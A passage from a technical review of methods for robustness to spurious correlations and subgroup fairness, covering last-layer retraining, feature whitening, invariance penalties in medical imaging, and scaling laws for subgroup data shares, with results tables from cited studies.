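The split also fails if the spurious feature is too weak. Its strength B must exceed 1.05 at ρ = 0.95 and 2.24 at ρ = 0.6.

The next table gives the worst-group accuracies that Li, Liu and colleagues list.

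| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| CNC | 88.5% | 88.8% | | 68.9% |
| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

NSF nearly matched group DRO on Waterbirds but trailed it by 4.6 points on CelebA and MNLI. Its lead on CivilComments is hard to judge because worst-group accuracy there depends heavily on how one defines the groups. In Park and colleagues' paper, group DRO scored 70.6% with sixteen groups and 80.4% with four.

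The neutral mean was essential on Waterbirds. When Li, Liu and colleagues replaced the inferred majority and minority with random examples, worst-group accuracy was only 74.0%. Transforming the features without balanced sampling gave 87.9%, balanced sampling alone gave 86.9%, and both together gave 91.4% in this ablation. Balanced sampling can therefore achieve much of the gain without changing the features.

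They also used the validation set to learn the transformation. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the method had access to data without the spurious correlation even though it used no subgroup labels.

Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NSF may not suit weaker biases. When they swapped the roles on CelebA, so that the model predicted sex and hair colour was the attribute, ordinary training already reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group. NSF raised this to 92.4% but lowered average accuracy from 98.6% to 95.8%.

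## Retraining the last layer: robust predictions from features that still encode the subgroup

In the ablation of NSF, balanced sampling alone reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without changing the features. Last-layer retraining builds on the same idea. It keeps the features from ordinary training and replaces only the final classifier, so it can test whether high worst-group accuracy requires features that are independent of subgroup within each class.

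### How retraining works

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their version deep feature reweighting. They first train a network with ERM on the whole training set. Then they discard its last linear layer, freeze the feature extractor, and compute features for a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. They fit the new last layer by logistic regression on these features.

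Kirichenko and colleagues build the balanced data from the validation set. They keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the other groups, which gives 4 × 133 = 532 images for Waterbirds and 4 × 182 = 728 for CelebA. The network has 2,048 features, more than the number of images in either balanced set, so they add a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

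The table shows their 2022 results. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| ERM with retrained last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Retraining matched group DRO on both datasets, but trailed it by 3.0 points on MNLI (74.7% against 77.7%). Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, whereas retraining needs them only for the validation set. But retraining also learns from the validation images, which include 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

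Another test shows why the ERM features were good enough. Kirichenko and colleagues pasted the test birds onto a plain grey background. A model trained on the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When every training bird had the matching background, these accuracies were 38.4% and 94.0%. A model trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The other models had therefore learned to recognize the birds almost as well, but misleading backgrounds led them to the wrong predictions.

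Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. A retrained last layer could not reliably recover the vehicle when the digit had always matched it in training, but it could when the correlation was 99%.

### An example with two features

Take again the 1,000 images in which half of the birds are waterbirds and the background matches the bird in 95% of cases. Let y be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let a be 1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose the representation has two coordinates,

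Φ₁ = y + noise and Φ₂ = a,

where the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. Within each class, Φ₂ reveals the background perfectly. The total variation distance between backgrounds is therefore 1, the largest possible violation of class-conditional invariance.

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an image shows a waterbird are

2Φ₁ + log(0.95/0.05) Φ₂ = 2Φ₁ + 2.94Φ₂.

With enough data, logistic regression learns these weights. In data with equal groups, the background carries no information about the bird, so the second weight becomes zero.

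| Data for the last layer | Weights | Accuracy, matching background | Accuracy, misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% correlation | 2 and 2.94 | 99.3% | 31.8% |
| Equal groups | 2 and 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The second classifier uses only Φ₁, which has the same distribution on both backgrounds within each class, so its predictions satisfy equalized odds exactly, even though the features are as far from invariance as they can be. Its accuracy on data like the training set is 84.1% instead of 96.0%.

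The background does not need a coordinate of its own. If the first coordinate were y + a + noise, weights of 2 and −2 would cancel the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's class scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of a bird score and a background score, so the additive example is a reasonable approximation there.

### How much the features reveal

If group-robust training worked mainly by improving the features, its advantage should remain after retraining every model's last layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this in 2022 by retraining the last layers of ERM and group DRO models on balanced data. The table gives worst-group accuracies, with early stopping for group DRO.

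| Dataset | ERM | ERM, retrained | Group DRO | Group DRO, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

Group DRO led ERM by 6.0 to 46.6 points before retraining. Afterwards it led by at most 1.7 points, and ERM was ahead on two datasets. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mostly improves the last layer. Their test measures how well a linear classifier can recover the class, so group DRO might still remove some subgroup information, as Goel and colleagues' estimate on digits suggested.

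The same distinction between the features and the last layer may explain why Sagawa and colleagues needed a strong penalty on weights. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues found that ERM had the lowest worst-group accuracy without such a penalty, but the features it learned gave the highest accuracy after they retrained the last layer, so the penalty had improved the last layer and not the features.

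Izmailov and colleagues also measured how well the features predict the attribute, by training a linear classifier on balanced data to predict the background instead of the bird. For an ERM network on Waterbirds, this classifier was at least 91.4% accurate in every group. Within each class, it therefore predicted "water" for at least 91.4% of the images on water and at most 8.6% of those on land. The difference between these rates implies that the total variation distance between the feature distributions for the two backgrounds is at least 0.83. Networks of this kind still reached a worst-group accuracy of about 91% in classifying birds after the last layer was retrained.

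Features that predict the class better can encode either more or less information about the subgroup. On MNLI, fine-tuning BERT raised the worst-group accuracy of a retrained classifier from 37.4% to 73.8%, and the accuracy of predicting negation from 69.9% to 83.6%. With DeBERTa-Large, a stronger language model, worst-group accuracy was higher (84.8%) and negation was harder to predict (68.3%). On CelebA, sex became harder to predict from the features of many models during training.

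Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning, though. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer to the features of a network trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and it reached 88.2%. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%. A larger network with more pretraining reached 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it.

### What fine-tuning changes

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that subgroups also differ in how much their features vary. They fine-tuned networks on four datasets and computed the covariance matrix of each group's features. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the variance in the direction in which the group's features vary most. In every class, this eigenvalue was at least as large for the rarer subgroup as for the common one, except in a single run for the non-blond class of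 CelebA.

If the population covariances differ, both class-conditional invariance and SCER's assumption of a shared covariance fail. But small samples tend to overestimate the largest eigenvalue, so group size may explain part of the pattern. The exception fits either explanation, because non-blond women and men are about equally common in the training data.

The class with the largest ratio between the two eigenvalues usually also had the largest accuracy gap. This is only a correlation, since LaBonte and colleagues did not test whether equalizing the eigenvalues would close the gap.

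LaBonte and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the classes are balanced during fine-tuning. On CelebA and CivilComments, drawing the rare class more often or giving it more weight helped at first, but the gain disappeared with longer training. They attribute this to overfitting the small group within the rare class, such as the 1,387 blond men in CelebA. Removing examples of the common class worked better on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, where it cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

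Their compromise removes some examples of the common class and then samples the classes equally. It reached 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, the best of the balancing methods they compared. With suitable balancing, larger pretrained models also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy. None of these changes uses an invariance penalty.

Poor balancing seems to do much of its damage in the last layer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), a model trained by ERM with extra weight on the rare class did very poorly on CelebA. Retraining that model's last layer on class-balanced data brought it within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced ERM model.

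Hill and colleagues also checked whether the features of each class collapse to a single point during training. If each class collapsed to its own point, the training features would satisfy class-conditional invariance and separate the classes perfectly. The variation within classes fell in the first few epochs but then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

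### Features that mix the class and the attribute

In the two-feature example, a linear classifier can remove the background completely. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) looked for features where this is impossible. They retrained networks for Waterbirds and for the skin-lesion data, in which only benign images have coloured bandages. To fill the missing group, they pasted bandages onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

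| Skin-lesion group | ERM | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no bandage | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, bandage | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no bandage | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted bandage | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 77.7% but made the predictions depend more on the bandage. The accuracy gap between images with and without a bandage grew from 5.7 to 18.1 points for benign lesions and from 0.6 to 12.8 points for malignant ones. This may be because the new layer learned to tell pasted bandages, which appeared only on malignant images, from real ones, which appeared only on benign images. On Waterbirds, however, retraining narrowed the gap from 13.1 to 4.2 points for landbirds and from 23.7 to 2.5 points for waterbirds.

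Heat maps for individual features suggest another reason. Some features responded only to the lesion and others only to the bandage. The new layer gave zero weight to many features, including ones that focused on the bandage. But it kept some features that responded to the lesion in images without a bandage and to the bandage in images with one. Subtracting a bandage feature cannot correct these mixed features, because they don't respond to the lesion when a bandage is present. Le and colleagues caution that heat maps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not extend to other datasets.

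### Whitening the features

Retraining on balanced data requires group labels. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) proposes whitening a trained network's features before fitting a linear classifier (a linear probe) to them, which doesn't require group labels. Whitening means subtracting the mean, rotating to uncorrelated directions, and rescaling each direction to variance 1.

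Their explanation starts from the usual penalty on squared weights. Let λ_k be the variance of the features in direction k, and let v_k be the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling to variance 1. A penalty of strength τ on the original weights then equals

τ Σ v_k² / λ_k,

so directions with high variance are cheap to use. For example, suppose a bird feature takes the values ±1 and a background feature the values ±5. To give images a score of ±1, the probe needs a weight of 1 on the bird, with a penalty of τ, or a weight of 0.2 on the background, with a penalty of only 0.04τ. The probe can then use the background for most images and fit the exceptions through noise in the other features. Whitening removes the price difference.

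Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned ten image networks each for Waterbirds and CelebA and five BERT models for MNLI, then fitted class-balanced probes to their features. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardization, which rescales each coordinate but leaves the correlations between them. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MNLI. They suggest that negation in MNLI may not be a high-variance feature and may be necessary for the right answer, as Joshi and colleagues argue.

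Whitening is an invertible linear transformation as long as every direction has some variance, so it changes neither the total variation distance between subgroups nor the mutual information I(Φ; A | Y). The gain on Waterbirds came entirely from a different choice of classifier, since the features held as much subgroup information as before.

Whitening does not in general reduce the weight on the spurious feature to zero. Holstege and colleagues analyze a model in which the class and the attribute each shift one feature, and both features have noise of standard deviation σ relative to a shift of ±1. Let ρ be the correlation between class and attribute. With many examples and even more pure noise features, the ratio of the attribute's weight to the class feature's weight, after adjusting for scale, approaches

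ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²).

If the attribute matches the class in 90% of examples, ρ is 0.8, and the ratio is 0.02 for σ = 0.1 but 0.59 for σ = 1. Whitening therefore nearly removes the shortcut when the class feature is precise but leaves much of it when that feature is noisy.

Adding whitening to last-layer retraining helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. In this version of Waterbirds, the validation set had the same correlation as the training set and contained only 13 waterbirds on land, which limited each balanced sample to 52 images. The penalty therefore influenced the result more than it would with 532 images.

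### Protection for later classifiers

Supporters of invariant features can reply that retraining fixes only one classifier. Anyone who later trains a new last layer on ERM features with correlated data may bring the shortcut back, whereas class-conditional invariance equalizes accuracy across subgroups within each class for every classifier built on the features. Izmailov and colleagues' results illustrate this risk, because the same ERM features gave 68.9% or 91.1% on Waterbirds depending on the last layer.

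However, the protection holds for only one definition of the classes. Suppose the features record the bird type and whether it is raining, and rain is equally common in all four groups. Among the rainy images, a classifier that predicts rain whenever it detects a waterbird would be right for 95% of those on water and 5% of those on land. It would violate equalized odds for rain, even though the features are invariant within each bird class.

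Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that this problem is general. Except in trivial cases, no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and also allow accurate predictions for both. This is because, when features are independent of subgroup within each class of one task, they differ overall between two subgroups only because the subgroups have different shares of those classes. Two distinct tasks cannot both explain the same difference. The main exception is when both subgroups have the same class shares in both tasks.

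Madras and colleagues had in mind buyers of representations, whose tasks may differ, so the theorem rules out a full guarantee for them. *Fair Representation* (2021) has a more positive result for approximate guarantees. A representation can limit violations of several fairness criteria at once, but fairer representations may have to carry less information about the label.

Invariant features keep their advantage for a single task with many users, provided that training achieves invariance. The adversarially trained features in Goel and colleagues' digit experiment still fully encoded the zigzag, so a later classifier could have used it. A direct test would fit many new last layers, some on strongly correlated data, to features trained for invariance and compare the worst results with those for ERM features. None of the retraining studies above includes this test.

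Retraining depends on having better-balanced data for each new classifier. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of rare to common group sizes from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out data. Retraining clearly beat ERM on the combined data only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. When the two were equally imbalanced, retraining gave no significant gain.

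The balanced data do not always need group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first model assigns to the correct class and γ sets the strength of the reweighting. This gives more weight to examples that the first model gets wrong, which often come from rare groups. Hill and colleagues argue that this method works by balancing the groups indirectly, and that such methods probably cannot do better than retraining with true group labels. When retraining does use group labels, it needs them only for the 1,199 validation images on Waterbirds, whereas the class-conditional penalties in earlier sections usually need the attribute for every training example.

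## Medical images: when removing subgroup information helps or harms

Last-layer retraining leaves subgroup information in the features and trains the classifier not to use it. In medical imaging, where networks can often predict a patient's sex, age or race from a scan, many researchers try to remove this information instead. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) examine when removing it improves accuracy. They mostly analyse marginal invariance, but repeat their experiments with a class-conditional method.

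### Three sources of bias

Jones and colleagues divide an image into disease features, caused by the patient's condition, and subgroup features, caused by the attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion is a disease feature and the colour of the surrounding skin is a subgroup feature. They call a dataset unbiased if subgroup features don't help predict the label once the disease features are known. A dataset can be biased because the disease looks different in the two subgroups, because it is more common in one of them, or because doctors or software label it differently in each. The table shows what each difference, on its own, means for the disease features.

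| What differs between subgroups | Independent of subgroup within each labelled class? | Independent of subgroup overall? |
|---|---|---|
| How the disease looks | No | Generally no |
| How common it is | Yes, if the labels are correct | No |
| How it is labelled | No | Yes |

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives clinical examples. If one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another, its scans show more advanced disease, so disease features differ between regions among sick patients. But if one racial group has a disease more often because of unequal access to healthcare, the disease still looks the same in sick patients from every group, so class-conditional invariance holds.

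Labels can be less accurate for one subgroup when software extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another. Suppose that 40% of patients are sick in both subgroups, but half of the sick patients in one subgroup are labelled healthy. Of every 80 patients labelled healthy in that subgroup, 20 are sick, compared with none in the other. Among patients labelled healthy, the distribution of a feature that shows the disease perfectly then differs between the subgroups by a total variation distance of 0.25. The feature still satisfies marginal invariance, because the disease is equally common in both subgroups. This agrees with Anthis and Veitch, who matched label errors to demographic parity.

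Jones and colleagues assume that all three differences are spurious, but they stress that an expert has to decide this in each case. Parikh and colleagues point out that if a difference in appearance is real, class-conditional invariance can stop the features from showing how ill a patient is. If sick patients in one subgroup have more severe disease, for example, the model has to give patients of different severity the same features, depending on their subgroup.

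### The proof that removal cannot be both effective and harmless

Let Φ be a representation with marginal invariance and Φ_ERM the representation from ordinary training. Jones and colleagues call the removal of subgroup information effective if it removes something that ordinary training would have kept:

I(Φ_ERM; A) > I(Φ; A) = 0 on the training data.

They call it harmless if Φ keeps everything in the image that helps to predict the label:

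I(Φ; Y) = I(X; Y) on the test data.

The proof assumes that a model trained in the ordinary way uses exactly the parts of the image needed to predict Y. With unbiased training data, the model would therefore use only the disease features, leaving no subgroup information to remove. So if removal is effective, the training data are biased.

For the test data, write D for the disease features and S for the subgroup features. An invariant Φ cannot use S, so I(Φ; Y) is at most I(D; Y). By the chain rule,

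I(X; Y) = I(D; Y) + I(S; Y | D).

Removal is harmless only if the last term is zero, which means the test data are unbiased. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once, so removal cannot be both effective and harmless.

The argument about training data relies on the assumption that features that depend only on the disease are independent of the subgroup, which is false if the disease is more common in one subgroup. For example, if 40% of men and 10% of women are sick and the scan shows the disease perfectly, the data count as unbiased, but the features from ordinary training still carry information about sex.

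The conclusion still follows from a shorter argument that does not divide the image into parts. If Φ is harmless, P(Y | X) can be computed from it. Suppose ordinary training keeps only what is needed for P(Y | X). Its features are then a function of Φ, so they contain no more information about the subgroup than Φ does. If Φ contains none, ordinary training had kept no subgroup information that needed to be removed.

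### What carries over to the class-conditional condition

The shorter argument also works within each class. If Φ is harmless and I(Φ; A | Y) = 0, then I(Φ_ERM; A | Y) = 0. So when the test data resemble the training data, class-conditional invariance also can't be both effective and harmless.

However, class-conditional invariance often requires removing less information than marginal invariance. When the scan shows the disease perfectly, ordinary training can produce features that encode only the disease, which satisfy class-conditional invariance without losing accuracy. Under Zhao and Gordon's bound, marginal invariance would force the error rates for men and women to add up to at least 30%.

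Removing subgroup information does harm when scans are ambiguous. In this example, the prevalences are the same as before, with equally many men and women, but the scan contains one sign that is correct for 80% of the patients in every group and also reveals the patient's sex. The table compares the most accurate classifier that uses both the sign and the patient's sex with one that uses only the sign.

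| Patients | Sign and sex | Sign only |
|---|---|---|
| Sick men | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy men | 80% | 80% |
| Sick women | 0% | 80% |
| Healthy women | 100% | 80% |
| All men | 80% | 80% |
| All women | 90% | 80% |

A woman with the sign has only a 31% chance of being sick, so the most accurate rule for women is to call them all healthy. A classifier that uses only the sign satisfies class-conditional invariance. It lowers accuracy among women by 10 points but raises worst-group accuracy from zero to 80%.

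Jones and colleagues measure mean accuracy in each subgroup, with sick and healthy patients pooled. By that measure, the change in the example does harm and brings no benefit. Their proof and experiments therefore do not show whether invariance improves worst-group accuracy as defined for Waterbirds.

The ranking of the same two classifiers reverses if the disease becomes as common in women as in men. When 40% of women are sick, the classifier that uses sex is right for 60% of women, while the other is still right for 80%. Removing subgroup information can therefore improve even mean accuracy if the test data lack the bias.

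The proof also assumes ideal training. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an invariance penalty might help a model trained on too little data by restricting what it can learn. Makar and colleagues saw such a gain on their bird images.

### Five datasets and eleven attributes

The experiments cover five collections of medical images, with sex, age, race or skin type as the attribute. Jones and Glocker report how well a classifier can predict each attribute from the image, which they call subgroup separability. This is a different measure from the distance between subgroups in feature space. The table gives the classifier's AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

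| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Retinas | 0.642 | 0.812 | |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 0.723 | 0.803 | |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin conditions | | | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC | Chest X-rays | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Separability should matter because

P(Y | X) = Σ_a P(Y | X, A = a) P(A = a | X).

If the image reveals the subgroup, a network can learn a separate rule for each subgroup, including any bias in its labels. Otherwise, it has to apply one blended rule to everyone. Jones and Glocker describe a test in which 25% of the sick patients in one subgroup were labelled "healthy". Accuracy on correctly labelled data did not fall significantly for any attribute with separability below 0.9. Above 0.9, the affected subgroup lost more accuracy as separability rose.

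For the main study, Jones and colleagues treated the original datasets as unbiased and made three biased versions of each by blurring, deleting, or relabelling as healthy the images of half of the sick patients in one subgroup. They compared ERM with an adversarial method for marginal invariance and with CFair, the class-conditional method from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. In total they trained 660 models, one for each combination of eleven attributes, four versions of the data, three methods and five random seeds, and tested them all on unaltered data.

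When the training data were also unaltered, the marginal method lowered accuracy or left it about the same in both subgroups for all eleven attributes, as the theorem predicts. Accuracy fell most when the attribute was hard to detect in the image. Jones and colleagues suggest that the signs of disease and subgroup are more entangled in such images, so removing the subgroup information also damages the disease information.

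With biased training data, the marginal method helped mainly when the bias came from blurred images and separability was high. In that case, it raised accuracy in the affected subgroup. It gave little benefit when the bias came from deleted or relabelled patients.

This pattern does not follow from the table of disease features. Marginal invariance suits label bias, yet the method had little effect there. Blurring breaks both conditions, which may be why a penalty can work. Only images of sick patients in one subgroup are blurred, so a penalty discourages the network from using the blur, which is absent from the test images.

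### The class-conditional repeat

Jones and colleagues report the same trends for CFair. CFair did not improve on ERM on unaltered data, and its effect on biased data again depended on separability. They pooled the three biases and measured this dependence with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1.

| Correlation between separability and change in accuracy | Marginal method | CFair |
|---|---|---|
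| Unaffected subgroup | 0.600 (p = 0.010) | 0.673 (p = 0.003) |
| Subgroup with the added bias | 0.564 (p = 0.017) | 0.600 (p = 0.010) |

The dependence was at least as strong for the class-conditional method, CFair. Its accuracy losses also appear to be larger, judging by the chart scales. On unaltered data, the scales run down to −30 points for CFair and −20 for the marginal method. For blurring they run down to −15 and −10 points, and for deleted and relabelled patients to −30 points for both methods.

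In theory, CFair should have done best when patients were deleted, because class-conditional invariance suits differences in prevalence. It did not, perhaps partly because the bias was mild. If 40% of a subgroup is sick, deleting half of the sick patients lowers the share to 25%. Makar and colleagues, who did find a benefit on chest X-rays, trained on data in which 90% of women and 10% of men had pneumonia.

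Another possible reason is that CFair minimizes the balanced error rate. As in the example with the ambiguous sign, giving both classes equal weight can lower a subgroup's mean accuracy while improving accuracy on its sick patients. The comparison with ERM therefore mixes the effect of aligning the features with the effect of balancing the classes.

It is also unclear how invariant the features were. Jones and colleagues chose one penalty strength per method for all datasets, making sure that the adversary did no better than always guessing the more common subgroup. But Goel and colleagues argue that an adversary's failure to predict the subgroup does not show that the features contain no information about it.

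The role of separability itself is uncertain, because the six attributes that are easiest to read all come from the two chest X-ray collections, which have more than 200,000 images each. The correlation could partly reflect the type of image or the amount of data. The eleven attributes also come from only five datasets, so they are not all independent observations.

*MEDFAIR* (2022), an earlier benchmark of eleven training methods on medical images, also includes CFair. Jones and colleagues cite it as finding no statistically meaningful differences among methods that remove subgroup information.

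### Choosing the wrong attribute

In one chest X-ray study, a disparity between men and women came from chest drains and ECG wires rather than from features related to sex. The model used them as signs of disease, and they were not equally common in both sexes. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, built a similar case from 3,225 CheXpert images. The label was fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was a pacemaker, whose presence agreed with the label for 95% of the patients of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, the pacemaker, the label and sex were all independent.

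ERM's accuracy was 89.8% on data like the training set and 65.9% on the test set. On this dataset and three non-medical ones, CFair generally did best when it aligned features across the attribute behind the shortcut, but it improved on ERM less than reweighting methods did. Aligning across the other attribute, which is sex in the medical dataset, was harmful and lowered AUROC by up to 0.14 on handwritten digits.

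The choice of subgroup matters because, within each class, a feature that records whether a patient has a pacemaker has a total variation distance of 1 between patients with and without one, but only 0.15 between the sexes. A penalty on differences between the sexes therefore has little effect on the shortcut.

Reweighting methods had the same problem. Averaged over the four datasets and two such methods, accuracy in the worse-off subgroup of the second attribute (sex, in the X-rays) was 70.5% with ERM. It was 69.4% when the methods balanced that attribute and 77.9% when they balanced the combinations of shortcut and label. Balancing the combinations of shortcut, label and second attribute did best, at 79.2%. Grouping by the second attribute thus helped only when the groups also took the shortcut into account. (Alloula and colleagues tuned the general training settings for ERM and took CFair's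 penalty strength from *MEDFAIR*, so CFair might do better with tuning of its own.)

### Nearly equal error rates at the cost of calibration

In 2026, Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on more than 100,000 CheXpert training images per task. The tasks were to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), with sex as the attribute. They removed half of the images of sick women from both the training and test data, so by the proof, invariance should not improve overall prediction.

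They matched the features with normalizing flows, invertible networks that reshape one distribution into another. The table gives the results at the strongest setting. The third column shows how well the best of several classifiers could predict sex from the features within a class. The last column shows how much the correction that the scores need differs between the sexes, in log-odds.

| Task and training | AUROC for disease | AUROC for sex within a class | Gap in equalized odds | Calibration gap |
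|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, ERM | 0.839 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.09 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.830 | 0.629 | 0.048 | 0.80 |
| Edema, class-conditional | 0.834 | 0.590 | 0.016 | 0.58 |
| Cardiomegaly, ERM | 0.848 | 0.978 | 0.092 | 0.19 |
| Cardiomegaly, marginal | 0.840 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.96 |
| Cardiomegaly, class-conditional | 0.844 | 0.616 | 0.014 | 0.74 |

Class-conditional matching almost closed the gap in equalized odds and lowered AUROC by 0.004 to 0.005, about as much as results vary between seeds. Its features still predicted sex better than chance, but the classifier's disease scores were closer to invariant, predicting sex within each class with AUROCs of only 0.513 and 0.515.

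The loss of calibration was much larger, and it follows from the condition itself. By Bayes' rule,

odds(Y = 1 | Φ, a) = [P(Φ | Y = 1, a) / P(Φ | Y = 0, a)] × odds(Y = 1 | a).

Under class-conditional invariance, the ratio in brackets is the same for both sexes, so the odds of disease at any given score must differ between men and women by the same factor as they do overall. In the test data, 20.5% of women and 30.9% of men had edema, a difference of 0.55 in log-odds. For cardiomegaly, the rates were 8.5% and 16.0%, a difference of 0.72. The measured gaps at a given score, 0.58 and 0.74, are very close to these values. A man's odds of edema were about 1.8 times those of a woman with the same score, so a doctor who reads the score as a probability would overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men.

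Parikh and colleagues also tried class-conditional adversarial training, but a classifier could still predict sex within each edema class with an AUROC of at least 0.94. Even so, the gap in equalized odds averaged 0.074, somewhat lower than with ERM. Because adversarial training may leave the features far from invariant, a poor result from it is weak evidence against invariance. This also applies to the study by Jones and colleagues, which used two adversarial methods.

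If the goal is equal error rates, one can also penalize the predictions directly. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes penalizing score differences that lead to missed or false diagnoses in the worst-served subgroup, across several attributes at once.

### Fairness at a new hospital

All these tests used images from the same source as the training data, apart from the biases the researchers added. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from other hospitals. Their six methods included ERM, group DRO, and both marginal and class-conditional adversarial training. For most tasks, they defined the fairness gap as the difference between subgroups in the share of sick patients the model missed,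 one of the two error rates that equalized odds requires to be equal.

On the Boston images, group DRO and marginal adversarial training could close a gap of about 20 points between age groups in detecting cardiomegaly while keeping AUROC similar. But a model that was fair in Boston was often not fair elsewhere. For 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps on the new data. For 3 others, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and on the new data was positive but weak.

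Low subgroup information was a better predictor of fairness at new hospitals, where models whose features revealed less about the patient's demographics were often the fairest. This supports removing subgroup information when a model will be used at a new hospital, but the correlations were calculated across all the training methods together, so they do not isolate the effect of class-conditional invariance.

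## Feature separation as a predictor of when data balance matters

The methods so far train models to satisfy class-conditional invariance, but researchers can also measure how closely an already trained model satisfies it. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between two subgroups of the same class in a trained network's feature space. They use this distance to predict whether a subgroup's accuracy will depend on its share of the training data.

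Collecting more data from a badly served subgroup is a common remedy that doesn't always work. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. Increasing an ethnic group's share of the data did not reliably raise accuracy for that group. At one hospital, adding patients from any other hospital raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other".

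### A scaling law for subgroup shares

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the loss in subgroup a as

loss(a) ≈ σ² n_a^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ,

where n_a is the number of training examples from the subgroup and n is the number from all subgroups. The constant σ sets how much the subgroup needs data of its own, τ how much it gains from data of any kind, and δ the loss that remains with unlimited data. If the subgroup is irrelevant to the prediction, σ is zero and its share makes no difference.

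When σ and p are the same for all subgroups, the average loss over the population is lowest when each subgroup's share of the training data is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 0.5, a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population should make up 19% of the training data.

In their 2021 experiments, Rolf and colleagues varied the shares of two subgroups in a training set of fixed size. Average loss changed little over a wide middle range of shares. On a task with photographs of animals and vehicles, it rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the images. Loss on each subgroup varied more than the average.

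The law is hard to use for planning because many combinations of constants fit the same data. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews in two genres, then used it to compute the best share of each genre for a new set of 40,000. Across ten random pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. Alloula and colleagues also got unstable fits on chest X-rays, probably because a larger share did not help some subgroups, so they fitted a straight line instead.

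### Three explanations that were not consistent

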